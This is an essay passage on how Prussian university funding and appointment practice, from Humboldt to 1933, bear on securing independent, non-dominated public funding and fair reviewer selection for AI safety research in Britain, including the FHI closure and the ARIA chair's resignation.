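The university's planned share of the grant was about 100,000 thalers, or 300,000 marks at three marks to the thaler. In 1896 the state gave it about 2.4 million marks, eight times as much. Over the 87 years from 1809, the yearly growth rate *g* follows from

300,000 × (1 + *g*)^87 = 2,400,000

which gives *g* ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percent a year. That looks modest, and one might expect well-managed land to come close to it.

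The average covers two very different periods. The state's payment grew by only about 1.2 percent a year from the planned sum over the first 61 years, reaching 641,000 marks by 1870, and then by about 5 percent a year over the next 26. An endowment might have met the university's needs for two generations, then fallen short just as expensive laboratories became important.

Wagner accepted that the income from crown estates had risen strongly, but he did not believe it had risen steadily or fast enough. The University of Greifswald offers a way to check this view because it had income from its own property. It spent 173,000 marks in 1834 and 282,000 in 1870, and took nothing from the state in either year. By 1896 its spending had risen to 793,000 marks, while its property brought in only 320,000. The state paid 308,000 marks of the difference, and most of the rest came from fees and other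 earnings.

Greifswald's income from property therefore grew by about 1 percent a year after 1834. If the income from Berlin's land had grown at the same rate from 1809, it would have reached about 710,000 marks in 1896, less than a third of what the state was paying. Berlin's land might have done better, because the officials had looked for estates close to the city, which later grew to well over a million people. Farmland there could have become very valuable as building land, though nobody could have counted on this in 1809.

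The university could also have protected itself by saving part of its income. If an endowment earns a yearly return *r* and spending has to grow at the rate *g* for ever, the capital needed at the start is

capital = first year's spending ÷ (*r* − *g*)

At a return of 4 percent, an endowment of 3.75 million thalers would provide 150,000 thalers a year without growth, which is within the range the officials had in mind. For that income to grow by 2.4 percent a year, the endowment would have to be 9.4 million. The state would have had to give two and a half times as much land to an institution that did not yet need the extra income. If costs grow faster than the return, as they did in Berlin after 1870, no endowment is large enough to pay for them forever.

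### The same calculation for AI safety research

Computing is to AI research roughly what laboratories were to Berlin, but its cost is rising much faster. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most computing-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the growth at 3.5 times a year. Developers' total spending on computing, which also covers running models for customers, is growing at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's spending is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling.

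Suppose a government gives an AI safety institute £1 billion, and the institute spends only the 4 percent annual return, £40 million. Suppose this pays for exactly the computing it needs in the first year, and the cost of that computing then grows as fast as training costs. The return covers 29 percent of the cost after one year and 8 percent after two. If the institute spends the capital as well, it runs out of money early in the fourth year, when it would need £1.7 billion.

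Berlin's fixed income would have covered only an eighth of the state's payment by 1896, after 87 years. At the growth rates for computing, an endowment gets to that point in about two years:

| What grows | Growth rate | Fixed income covers half after | Fixed income covers an eighth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money for Berlin, 1809–1896 (Wagner) | 2.4 percent a year | 29 years | 87 years |
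| Training costs since 2016 (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.4 times a year | 9.5 months | 29 months |
| OpenAI's computing (Epoch AI) | 3 times a year | 7.6 months | 23 months |
| Training costs, latest estimate (Epoch AI) | 3.5 times a year | 6.6 months | 20 months |
| Anthropic's computing (Epoch AI) | 4 times a year | 6 months | 18 months |

Such growth can't last for decades. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If that quadrupled every year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion, a sizeable share of the world economy. But a slowdown in 2030 wouldn't help an endowment that had already fallen hopelessly behind by 2028.

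A better objection is that safety researchers do not have to train the largest models, so their needs may not grow as fast as a developer's. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, so a researcher with a fixed budget can run a larger experiment every year or repeat an old one for less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that the price of using a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

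Whether a fixed income is enough depends on the research. A mathematician working on learning theory needs little computing, and someone studying how a small open model represents a lie could manage on a fixed income for years. But a tester has to examine the newest model, and some faults may appear only in systems of that size. Over two years, the amount of computing a fixed budget can buy grows about 2.2-fold, while the amount used for the largest models grows 25-fold. Developers face a similar problem. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that computing costs are plummeting but use is growing faster, so total spending keeps climbing.

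An endowment could therefore support theory and work on smaller models, but it could not by itself keep researchers close to the most capable systems. Only shares in AI companies are likely to rise in value as fast as the cost of computing, and holding them would give the fund a stake in those companies' success.

### Public money beside the developers' spending

In October 2026 the British government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is more than four times the budget of the Alignment Project, including the money from companies and foundations.

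Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $161 million in about a day and a half. OpenAI spends that amount slightly faster, since it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The £120 million was part of a wider package for AI security and British AI companies. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) compares the package with Anthropic's operating expenses of more than $12 billion in the previous year. The package is less than 7 percent of those expenses.

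These comparisons exaggerate the problem, because most of the developers' computing serves customers or trains new models. A drug regulator does not need to spend as much on checking a medicine as the manufacturer spent on developing it. An independent tester needs enough money to test thoroughly, and £120 million buys a great many tests. That sum would not, however, pay for training a leading model from scratch under different conditions to find out what makes it deceptive.

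The difference in scale affects independence when a public body relies on gifts to make up for it. The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, whose main purpose is to use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, twice the government's funding. The lab's work may never require it to publish anything unwelcome about either company. A safety institute that relied on such credits to test the companies that gave them would have to consider that a harsh report might reduce its supply.

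### What each remedy protects and what it costs

An endowment gives the strongest protection against a change of minister. A £1 billion fund that yields £40 million a year could pay for 200 researchers at £200,000 each, including overheads, and no budget crisis would end their jobs. The state has to find the £1 billion at the start, but if it borrows the money at 4 percent, the interest is £40 million a year, the same as a yearly grant would cost. The main difference for the government is that it can't later decide to stop paying.

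The trustees could instead spend the capital over ten years. If the rest earns 4 percent in the meantime, £1 billion provides about £123 million a year. The field may have little time, so three times the income for a decade is probably worth more than a small income for a century. But the researchers will need new money at the end, and in the last few years they may start to worry about who will provide it.

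Governments more often promise money for several years at once. *DSIT's £55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* (2025) sets out the British science ministry's research budget of £58.5 billion for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. UKRI, the national research funder, has committed £1.6 billion over four years to AI research in general, not specifically to safety. A settlement of this kind lets a laboratory hire people for longer than a year and takes little flexibility from the state. Custom and political embarrassment bind the government to it more than law does. Burnham broke up the science ministry within a year of the budget announcement, though researchers did not necessarily lose any of the promised money.

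The way a funder releases money can also weaken a long-term promise. UKRI announced up to £60 million for two new AI research laboratories but released only about £8 million to each at first. The rest was to follow an assessment in autumn 2026. This guards against wasting public money on a laboratory that never gets going, but it left nearly three quarters of the money dependent on the funder's approval after work had begun. For research that might embarrass the government, the funder could limit such an assessment to questions like whether the laboratory has hired staff and kept proper accounts.

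A levy on developers deals best with growth because its income would rise with their spending. A charge of half a percent on computing spending of $90 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI spend together, would raise $450 million. The law would set the rate, and the money would go to an arm's-length fund in which the companies had no vote. Wagner's argument for charging students higher fees for Berlin's expensive institutes also supports such a levy. He thought the state should pay for the part of a public service that serves everyone, and those who directly benefit from the service or cause its costs should pay part of the cost. AI developers do both, since they use the results of safety research and their products make it necessary.

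Other industries already pay such charges. Britain introduced a compulsory levy on gambling companies in April 2025 to replace voluntary donations, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research. In the United States, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews them. A levy that needed regular renewal would give AI developers the same opportunity to bargain, so the rate should stay in force until parliament votes to change it.

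A levy has three further drawbacks. The fund would depend on the AI industry's growth, so although no single company could punish a finding by withholding its payment, a finding that slowed the whole industry would shrink the fund. Finance ministers might also cut the ordinary research budget once the levy money arrived, leaving researchers no better off. Much of the spending takes place in the United States, so a British government might have to charge for sales in Britain instead, which would raise far less.

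Several Prussian universities already drew on both endowments and state grants. In 1896 Göttingen received 625,000 marks from foundations and dedicated funds and 361,000 from the state, and Greifswald combined income from its land with a state grant. AI safety research could also use both, divided according to how fast each cost grows. In Berlin the average full professor's salary considerably more than doubled between 1834 and 1896, a rise of well over 1 percent a year. Land income like Greifswald's would have fallen somewhat behind salaries, but far less than it fell behind laboratory costs.

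An endowment could therefore pay for a core of permanent research posts, while a levy paid for computing. If the levy failed or parliament cut it, the researchers could still write and criticise, though they could no longer run the largest experiments. The yearly budget could still pay for tests that ministers order for their own decisions, since the government has its own reasons to keep funding them. Salaries in AI are rising faster than those of Prussian professors did, so the endowment would need additions, and each addition would give the government of the day some influence. This mixture has more parts to administer than a single grant, but a hostile minister would have to attack several of them to silence the researchers.

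Sharing the cost between countries would also help, because the British institute would then depend less on any one government. Wagner complained that rich German states without universities, such as the Hanseatic cities and Brunswick, educated their young people at their neighbours' expense, and he wanted them to pay a lump sum. Countries that rely on the institute's published findings could contribute to its costs in the same way.

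### Money that parliament cannot withdraw

Schuckmann's complaint about institutions that no longer need the king also applies in a democracy. Voters elect a parliament partly to decide how to spend public money, and they may prefer hospitals to AI research. If an earlier parliament has given the money away for good, they can no longer make that choice. The institution may also decline. Its trustees can appoint their friends, or its researchers can go on studying a danger that has passed, and outsiders can do little about it. Berlin's academy was old and respected in 1810, but it achieved little.

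The objection is strong against a body that makes decisions for other people. A fund that could ban a model or fine a company should answer to elected politicians. Researchers who only publish findings have no such power, and parliament can ignore them. The public loses some control over the money, but it gains a source of information that voters need to judge the government and that the government of the day cannot shut down.

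Any British parliament can repeal a law that an earlier one passed, including a law that created an endowment. But the government would have to bring in a bill and defend it in public. A minister can let a yearly grant lapse by leaving a line out of the budget, and few people may notice. Britain already pays its judges in a way similar to an endowment. Their salaries come from a permanent fund without a yearly vote, so that a government that loses a case cannot threaten their pay.

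Parliament can keep other forms of control through the founding law, which can fix the fund's purpose, require published accounts and let the national auditor inspect them. None of these lets a minister punish researchers for a particular finding. Spending the fund's capital over ten years also answers much of the objection about future voters, because they can decide two or three parliaments later whether the research is worth funding again.

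## Who chooses the researchers

Whoever picks the researchers can influence what they find, even when the funding is secure. Humboldt gave this choice to the state. People who cite him in defence of university self-government usually leave this out.

### Why Humboldt wanted the state to appoint professors

Humboldt wrote that the appointment of professors "must be reserved exclusively to the state". The faculties were to have only as much influence as a sensible and fair supervisory board would choose to allow them, so officials could consult professors but did not have to.

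Humboldt worried about institutions as well as ministers, because an institution that has adopted one outlook tends to stifle others. Suppose philosophers of one school hold most of the chairs in a faculty and elect a successor whenever a colleague dies. They may all honestly believe that the best candidate is the one who asks the questions they consider important. After a generation, only their school is left in the faculty, though nobody planned to exclude the others. An outsider who can appoint someone from a rival school can prevent this, and in Prussia that outsider was the state.

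Humboldt thought friction between professors was healthy and necessary, but that their daily clashes could also shift their point of view without their intending it. A professor who has argued with a colleague for ten years is poorly placed to judge that colleague's favourite student. If professors were as envious and one-sided as Humboldt believed, a faculty vote on a new chair would often end in a bargain between disciplines.

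Humboldt's remaining reason for having the state appoint professors was its direct interest in the universities. The state had no such interest in the academy, and he let the academy elect its own new members, with the king only confirming its choice. But a society that elects its own members can become as uniform in outlook as a faculty can, and Humboldt relied only on rivalry with the university to prevent that.

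### Appointment as a means of control

A state that appoints professors may not need to give them orders. A minister who dislikes criticism of his economic policy can appoint economists who agree with it and then fully respect their freedom. Humboldt himself influenced the plans for his university through his choice of people. According to Tenorth, he kept Fichte out of the planning, although Schleiermacher took part. Fichte wanted the university to educate its students' characters, an idea quite foreign to Humboldt. Fichte still got a chair, but by then the plans followed other people's ideas.

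Humboldt wanted the state to appoint professors. He may have used this power well, but he proposed nothing to stop a worse official from using it badly, and later Prussian governments abused it for political ends.

How much control a government gains by appointing researchers depends largely on how long they serve. If professors serve for thirty years, about one chair in thirty falls vacant each year, and a government that lasts five years fills about a sixth of them. If they have three-year contracts, the same government decides on every post at least once, and everyone who hopes for renewal knows it. An official who appoints a researcher for life gives up control over her when she starts, so she can reach her findings independently of the state even though it chose her.

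A permanent post does not protect people who are still waiting for one. A young economist who hopes for a chair may write with the minister in mind, and if professors made the appointment, she would write with them in mind instead.

### The German Research Foundation

The state chooses researchers directly when a minister or official names them. Humboldt's officials did this in Berlin when they asked around about a scholar, negotiated his salary and submitted his name to the king. The profession chooses when people already working in a field decide who joins them or gets money. An arm's-length body falls between the two because the government sets its budget and appoints its heads, but its staff and panels choose researchers without instructions from ministers.

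German universities long combined the first two methods. A committee of professors drew up a list, usually of three names, and the minister picked one. In many German states the head of the university now makes the final choice.

For research grants, Germany comes closer to choice by the profession. The German Research Foundation (DFG) is the country's main funder of university research. It is legally a private association whose members are mostly universities and research organisations, though nearly all its money comes from the federal and state governments. Every four years, researchers at these institutions elect colleagues to its review boards. There are about fifty boards, with some 650 members in all. A typical proposal goes through four steps:

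1. The DFG's office picks outside reviewers who know the subject and have no close tie to the applicant.
2. The reviewers assess the proposal in writing.
3. The elected board for that field checks the quality of the reviews, compares the proposal with others and recommends whether to fund it.
4. A joint committee makes the decision. Researchers hold 39 of its 73 votes, so the governments cannot outvote them.

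One person acting alone would have trouble favouring a friend, because the board does not pick the reviewers and the reviewers do not rank the proposals. Researchers who think a board has treated their subject badly can vote for other members at the next election.

Elections do less for a new field. Researchers vote within established subjects, so most people working on AI safety would vote as computer scientists, and other computer scientists would far outnumber them. Even a fairly elected board might consider their questions marginal for years, so Humboldt's danger from within could remain.

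### The Haldane principle

British ministers are supposed to leave decisions about individual grants to experts. This is called the Haldane principle, after Richard Haldane, a politician who had studied in Göttingen and who led an inquiry into the organisation of government in 1918. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 put it into law for the national research funder, UKRI. Section 103 defines it roughly as the principle that decisions on research proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for instance by having other researchers peer review them.

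The minister gives UKRI its money and may attach broad priorities. One of UKRI's councils then invites proposals and sends them to outside experts, and applicants can usually answer the experts' criticisms. A panel ranks the proposals, and the council funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out.

The clause is weaker than its reputation suggests. It requires the minister only to "have regard to" the principle, or take it into account, when funding or directing UKRI. The principle applies to individual proposals, so a minister can still choose to have a large programme on AI for industry and none on AI safety. It also does not specify who should evaluate the proposals.

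Ministers also choose the heads of funding councils. UKRI's *Preferred candidate named for Research England Executive Chair* reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, named Christopher Smith as the preferred candidate to lead the council that funds English universities. The head does not decide on each grant, but can change which experts the council consults.

Section 103 does not cover two British bodies that are important to AI safety. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a partner in the Alignment Project, is governed by its own law and is not part of UKRI. Both can use expert review, as the Alignment Project did, but section 103 does not require ministers to respect the results.

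### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It was one of the first academic groups to work on AI safety. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although in its later years most of its researchers were not philosophers. It ran into trouble with its own university rather than with a government minister.

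*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's first researchers, describes how the faculty affected whom FHI could hire. In the early years, some appointment panels included outside faculty members, so FHI had to favour candidates whose work they would understand. It was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted FHI £13.3 million. The donation behind the grant was then the largest in the faculty's history, but much of the money stayed unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring.

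The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff at its peak. In 2020 the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising, and many of the researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg writes that one small grant took 308 emails to reach its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom spoke of "a pressure to conform" in a statement to The Guardian.

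Oxford has publicly explained the closure only in general terms. A spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that closing the institute had been a difficult decision. The university said in a statement, quoted by Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that it regularly considered the best structures for its research and recognised FHI's important contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him more specifically that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment. The detailed case against the faculty therefore comes almost entirely from people who worked at FHI.

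Several of those people also blamed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he told Bostrom that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research before the institute's relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

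The institute's reputation suffered further in January 2023, when a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had played no part in the institute's closure.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty measured success by well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI measured it by ideas that could improve the world. This difference is close to what Humboldt meant by an institution's spirit, and it could arise without bad faith on either side. The philosophers had some reason to be uneasy, since they were responsible for an institute that was larger than their own faculty and worked on subjects many of them did not know.

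Ough mentions the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same faculty but a more conventional one. It was still open when he wrote in November 2024, but closed at the end of July 2025. Its survival had suggested that FHI could have survived too if it had behaved more conventionally. The closure weakens that comparison, though it does not show that the faculty was at fault in either case.

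FHI also had a strong spirit of its own. It hired people for two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that it offered about 30 percent of them an extension. Short contracts let it take chances on unusual candidates and drop anyone who did not fit. If FHI had been the only place to study AI safety, entry to the field would have depended on the taste of a few people in one office.

Humboldt would have let a minister overrule the faculty. That might have saved FHI, but it would have given the government a say in every other appointment at Oxford. FHI's AI governance group took a less drastic course in 2021, when it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it did well as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The rest of the institute discussed becoming independent or moving to the physics department but did neither, partly because staff valued their connection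 with Oxford. A public funder could make such moves easier by letting a grant follow the researcher to a new employer. A faculty that blocked an appointment would then risk losing the grant as well as the researcher.

### ARIA's chair and Anthropic

Matt Clifford became the first chair of ARIA, a public funder, in July 2022 and later advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role*. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They assessed the conflict of interest and decided that he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and did not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

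The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about what she called "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal (stepping out of particular decisions).

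Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He wrote on X the next day that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), another letter to the government, Liam Byrne asked ministers to publish the assessment and the advice behind it. He also asked whether they would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

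McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He said Clifford would stay under stricter conditions until 6 November so that ARIA could prepare for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures. He described the conditions in detail but did not say whether any conflict of interest would be too serious for them to manage.

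The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, among other AI suppliers. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in their commercial discussions and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers. There is no evidence that he used his position to help Anthropic.

Recusal works well for decisions such as licences, where everyone can see which ones concern Anthropic, but it is harder to apply to research. If ARIA had to choose between a programme on deception by AI models and one on robotic hands, only the first could produce findings that embarrass Anthropic, even if neither proposal mentioned the company. The stricter conditions did cover decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly. But much of ARIA's research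 involves AI, so if Clifford had followed those conditions exactly for years, he would have missed much of the board's business.

Officials had known about the job for more than a month and thought the conflict manageable. Clifford resigned four days after the public found out. Parliament's questions probably mattered more than the private assessment. A body that selects researchers should therefore publish its leaders' outside interests before they take effect. A public funder could also bar its chair from working for a developer. This would exclude some able candidates, but the funder would still have others to choose from and needs only one.

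Returning the choice to ministers would not remove such ties. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the AI Security Institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The committee that advised him on the job wrote in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that people could reasonably worry about unfair access and influence within the government. Sunak confirmed he would not advise the company on specific matters of British policy.

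### Who could judge a proposal without a stake

A funder can find one chair without ties to developers much more easily than dozens of expert reviewers without ties to anybody. FHI's former staff show how closely connected the field is. Jan Leike worked there before leading alignment research at OpenAI, and then moved to Anthropic. Jade Leung belonged to FHI's AI governance group in 2017 and was later the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. If another former FHI researcher applied for public money, a panel of well-known experts might easily include Leike or Leung, along with someone whose salary comes from the foundation that was once FHI's largest funder.

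Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in a small field. Suppose a panel member has a one in ten chance of being a friend, rival or former colleague of each applicant, and has to judge 100 proposals. The chance that she has no tie to any of the applicants is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. In a large field where the chance of a tie is one in a hundred, it is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. A funder for AI safety research that insisted on reviewers with no ties would find hardly any.

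A reviewer usually leaves the room when the panel discusses someone she knows. On a panel of ten, each proposal would lose one member on average, and the other nine could still decide. But the proposals compete for the same money, so she can help a friend by marking down his rivals after she returns. The funder can prevent this by moving her to a panel that does not consider his proposal or any competing with it.

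People with a weaker stake also tend to know less about the work:

| Possible judge | What they can judge well | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a developer | Whether an experiment would work on the newest models | Salary, shares and loyalty to the company |
| Researcher at a safety non-profit | Whether the question is new and matters to the field | Friendships, and competition for the same grants |
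| Computer scientist in a neighbouring field | Whether the methods are sound | Competition between fields, and doubts about the whole subject |
| Safety engineer from aviation or medicine | Whether the result would convince a regulator | Habits from an industry with different problems |
| Civil servant | Whether the government needs the answer | The minister's current plans |

Computer scientists' doubts are an obstacle. Sandberg recalls that people working on AI were once sceptical that AI safety contained any science, and FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to persuade them. A panel of only such outsiders might have rejected early work that later proved important, but insiders choosing alone could keep funding a fashionable method long after outsiders had found the flaw in it.

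No group in the table should therefore decide alone. Developers' employees could advise in writing on whether an experiment is feasible, but would have no vote. Computer scientists and statisticians from outside the field could then reject proposals whose methods would not answer their own question. A panel of independent safety researchers and outsiders would choose among the rest.

Humboldt similarly separated testing schoolteachers' competence from selecting them for posts. Tenorth explains that Humboldt wanted a general state examination because he thought a test taken only on entry to a particular post gave too little protection against mediocre candidates. Passing did not oblige any school to take the candidate.

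Two further rules would make it harder for a panel to impose a single outlook. Each member could be allowed to fund one sound proposal a year that the others had rejected, provided she explained her choice publicly. The panel could also draw lots between proposals it cannot separate on merit, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does. A lottery prevents favouritism, but it is fair only if the proposals in it are about equally good, so the panel should use it only for close cases.

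Even a well-designed panel can be wrong about a whole line of research. If the state divided its money between two or three funders with different reviewers, a researcher turned down by one could apply to another. This would duplicate some administration, and the field may have too few qualified reviewers to staff several panels. The funders could ease the shortage by sharing reviewers from neighbouring fields, as long as each kept its own panel for the final choice.

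## What keeps a paying state from interfering

A fair panel gives researchers little security if a minister can cancel the grants it awards. Most ministers never would, and a researcher may never encounter one who does in her whole career. Political philosophers disagree about whether this absence of interference is enough to make her free.

### Non-interference and non-domination

On a common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit considers this standard too low. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the problem with slaves whose kindly master mostly leaves them alone. On the common view, these slaves have a good deal of freedom and gain more by learning to keep their master in a good mood. Pettit avoids both conclusions by defining freedom as non-domination, which people have to the extent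 that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis".

In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit gave the example of the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

Similarly, a laboratory that a friendly ministry has funded for twenty years enjoys non-interference, but it has non-domination only if an unfriendly minister could not cut off its money because of a finding. The same condition applies to independence from AI developers.

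Power can be arbitrary in this sense and still be predictable, since a slave can learn to predict his master. Some of Pettit's followers call a power arbitrary unless effective and widely known rules control it, while others call it arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it themselves. A parliament that debates the research budget in public and cuts every grant by a tenth can pass either test, but a minister who cancels one grant because he dislikes a report fails both. One can often tell the difference by asking whether he would have cancelled the grant if the report had reached the opposite conclusion.

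Critics reply that non-domination is just a more obscure name for security against interference. Pettit answers that people with an exceptionally kind master may be fairly secure, but they still have a master. The difference also matters in practice for researchers. A ten-year project will probably outlast the minister who approved it. And readers who wonder whether a safety report is honest can look up the law that protects its authors, but have no way to check the minister's intentions.

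Researchers also need non-interference. Even public and fair rules can be so detailed that researchers spend much of their time on forms, and Humboldt would have disliked that as much as a minister interfering in their research.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody can be completely free from domination. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, none of whom could overpower the slave alone, though any two could together. Pettit might reply that none of the three therefore dominates the slave. Simpson points out that the slave would still be wise to flatter them all. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, because enough of them could always join forces. Simpson concludes that freedom also requires civic virtue, as older republican writers believed.

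A law protects researchers only while enough legislators, judges and officials are willing to uphold it. But non-domination comes in degrees. A researcher whose job depends on one minister's goodwill is much more exposed to interference than one whom a minister could remove only by persuading several hundred members of parliament and a court.

### Humboldt's trust in officials

Humboldt mainly asked the state not to interfere. He wanted it to remember that it was a hindrance and to trust that free scholarship would serve it. In the memorandum, he reasoned that a mistaken theory always does harm in the practical work of a state, so officials who understood scholarship correctly would also treat it better. His approach resembles that of the old handbooks that taught princes to rule well. Republicans in Pettit's sense instead want to make the master "less of a master", whatever his character.

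Humboldt relied on understanding, but he also wanted the institutions to have a few simple laws that would reach deeper than usual. He left the content of these laws for a later discussion of each institution. His plan to give the university land would have protected its professors' pay. The plan failed after Schuckmann's letter about scholars' stomachs, and the professors remained dependent on the goodwill of the king and his ministers.

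### The dismissal of de Wette

In March 1819 a theology student named Karl Sand stabbed the playwright August von Kotzebue to death for political reasons. Wilhelm de Wette, who had taught theology at the University of Berlin since it opened, wrote a letter of comfort to Sand's mother, and the authorities got hold of it.

The larger German states used the murder to justify acting against the universities. Their ministers met at Carlsbad and agreed on decrees that became law throughout the German Confederation on 20 September. Governments had to remove professors who were notorious for bad beliefs and involved in student unrest, and no other German state could then employ them.

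According to Lenz (1910), in *Geschichte der Königlichen Friedrich-Wilhelms-Universität zu Berlin*, de Wette was the first victim. The king ordered his dismissal on 18 September and signed it on the 30th. The king wrote that it would violate his conscience to keep entrusting young people to a man who thought assassination justified under certain conditions. De Wette denied having justified the murder even indirectly. He admitted only that he had stressed the sinfulness of the deed less thoroughly in a letter of comfort than he had when talking to students.

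De Wette asked for a court of people competent to judge the matter. The university's senate met twice on 4 October and unanimously approved two petitions drafted by Savigny, the law professor. One reminded the minister of de Wette's legal right to appear before a judge. The king replied that the senators could not have read the letter with proper attention, and refused to reconsider. Since de Wette had no private means, the senate asked that he keep his salary. The minister offered him a charitable payment instead, as if he had died, and de Wette refused it.

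The minister was Altenstein, who had proposed the gift of land to the university in 1809. Lenz infers from his wording that he carried out the order reluctantly, but he later wrote to de Wette about the "criminal principles" in the letter. Schuckmann, who by then ran the police, approved the text of the dismissal. Humboldt was also a minister again. On 8 September the ministers had complained to the king that the police were investigating arbitrarily, and Lenz attributes the complaint to Humboldt and two other liberals. The king called their mistrust blameworthy, and Humboldt lost his post at the end of the year. At least two men in the government, Altenstein and Humboldt, understood what a university needed, but they could not get de Wette a hearing.

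The ban on hiring also meant that scholars could no longer escape one German state's interference by moving to another, as Schleiermacher had thought they could. A few years later, Berlin suspended the philosopher Friedrich Eduard Beneke, and he lost an appointment at Jena, in another German state, as a result. De Wette eventually became a professor in Basel, outside the German Confederation.

Personal goodwill did protect some people. Schuckmann and his allies tried several times to get rid of Schleiermacher, and Altenstein shielded him. Later in the 1820s the government stopped applying the edicts but kept them in force. Professors could work in peace again, though on Pettit's view they were hardly freer than before, because the king could resume the dismissals whenever he liked.

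### Althoff, Arons and 1933

Friedrich Althoff managed Prussia's universities from the ministry between 1882 and 1907. He consulted his own network of scholars about candidates, negotiated privately with the people he wanted and overrode faculties that disagreed. In 1895 he gave a chair at Marburg, against the faculty's wishes, to Emil von Behring, who later won the first Nobel Prize in medicine. Humboldt had hoped for this kind of result when he reserved appointments to the state. But the sociologist Max Weber complained that Althoff's methods corrupted young academics, who learned to please the ministry.

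The Prussian government could interfere even with lecturers it did not pay. Leo Arons, a physicist at Berlin, was a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer with the right to teach but no state salary, and he was wealthy enough not to need one. He was also an active Social Democrat, and the ministry wanted him removed. The faculty, which had authority over such lecturers, refused to remove him for his politics. In 1898 Prussia passed a law, known as the Lex Arons, that placed these lecturers under state discipline. The faculty acquitted him in the first hearing under the law, but in January 1900 the government overruled it and withdrew his right to teach.

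Nobody had accused Arons of bad physics or of preaching socialism in his lectures. An endowment would not have helped him, because the state controlled his licence to teach and did not need to touch his income. Ordinary law is also weak protection, because a government can have it changed, as this one did when the old rules protected Arons.

The Weimar constitution of 1919 declared scholarship and its teaching free and promised them the state's protection. In March 1933 parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. In April the government used this power to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included professors. *Higher education postcard* (Jones, 2024) recounts that Berlin's university dismissed its Jewish staff and purged its student body. The government now had parliament's powers and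 the courts did not resist, much as Simpson's masters might join forces against the slave.

### Great scholarship under the same state

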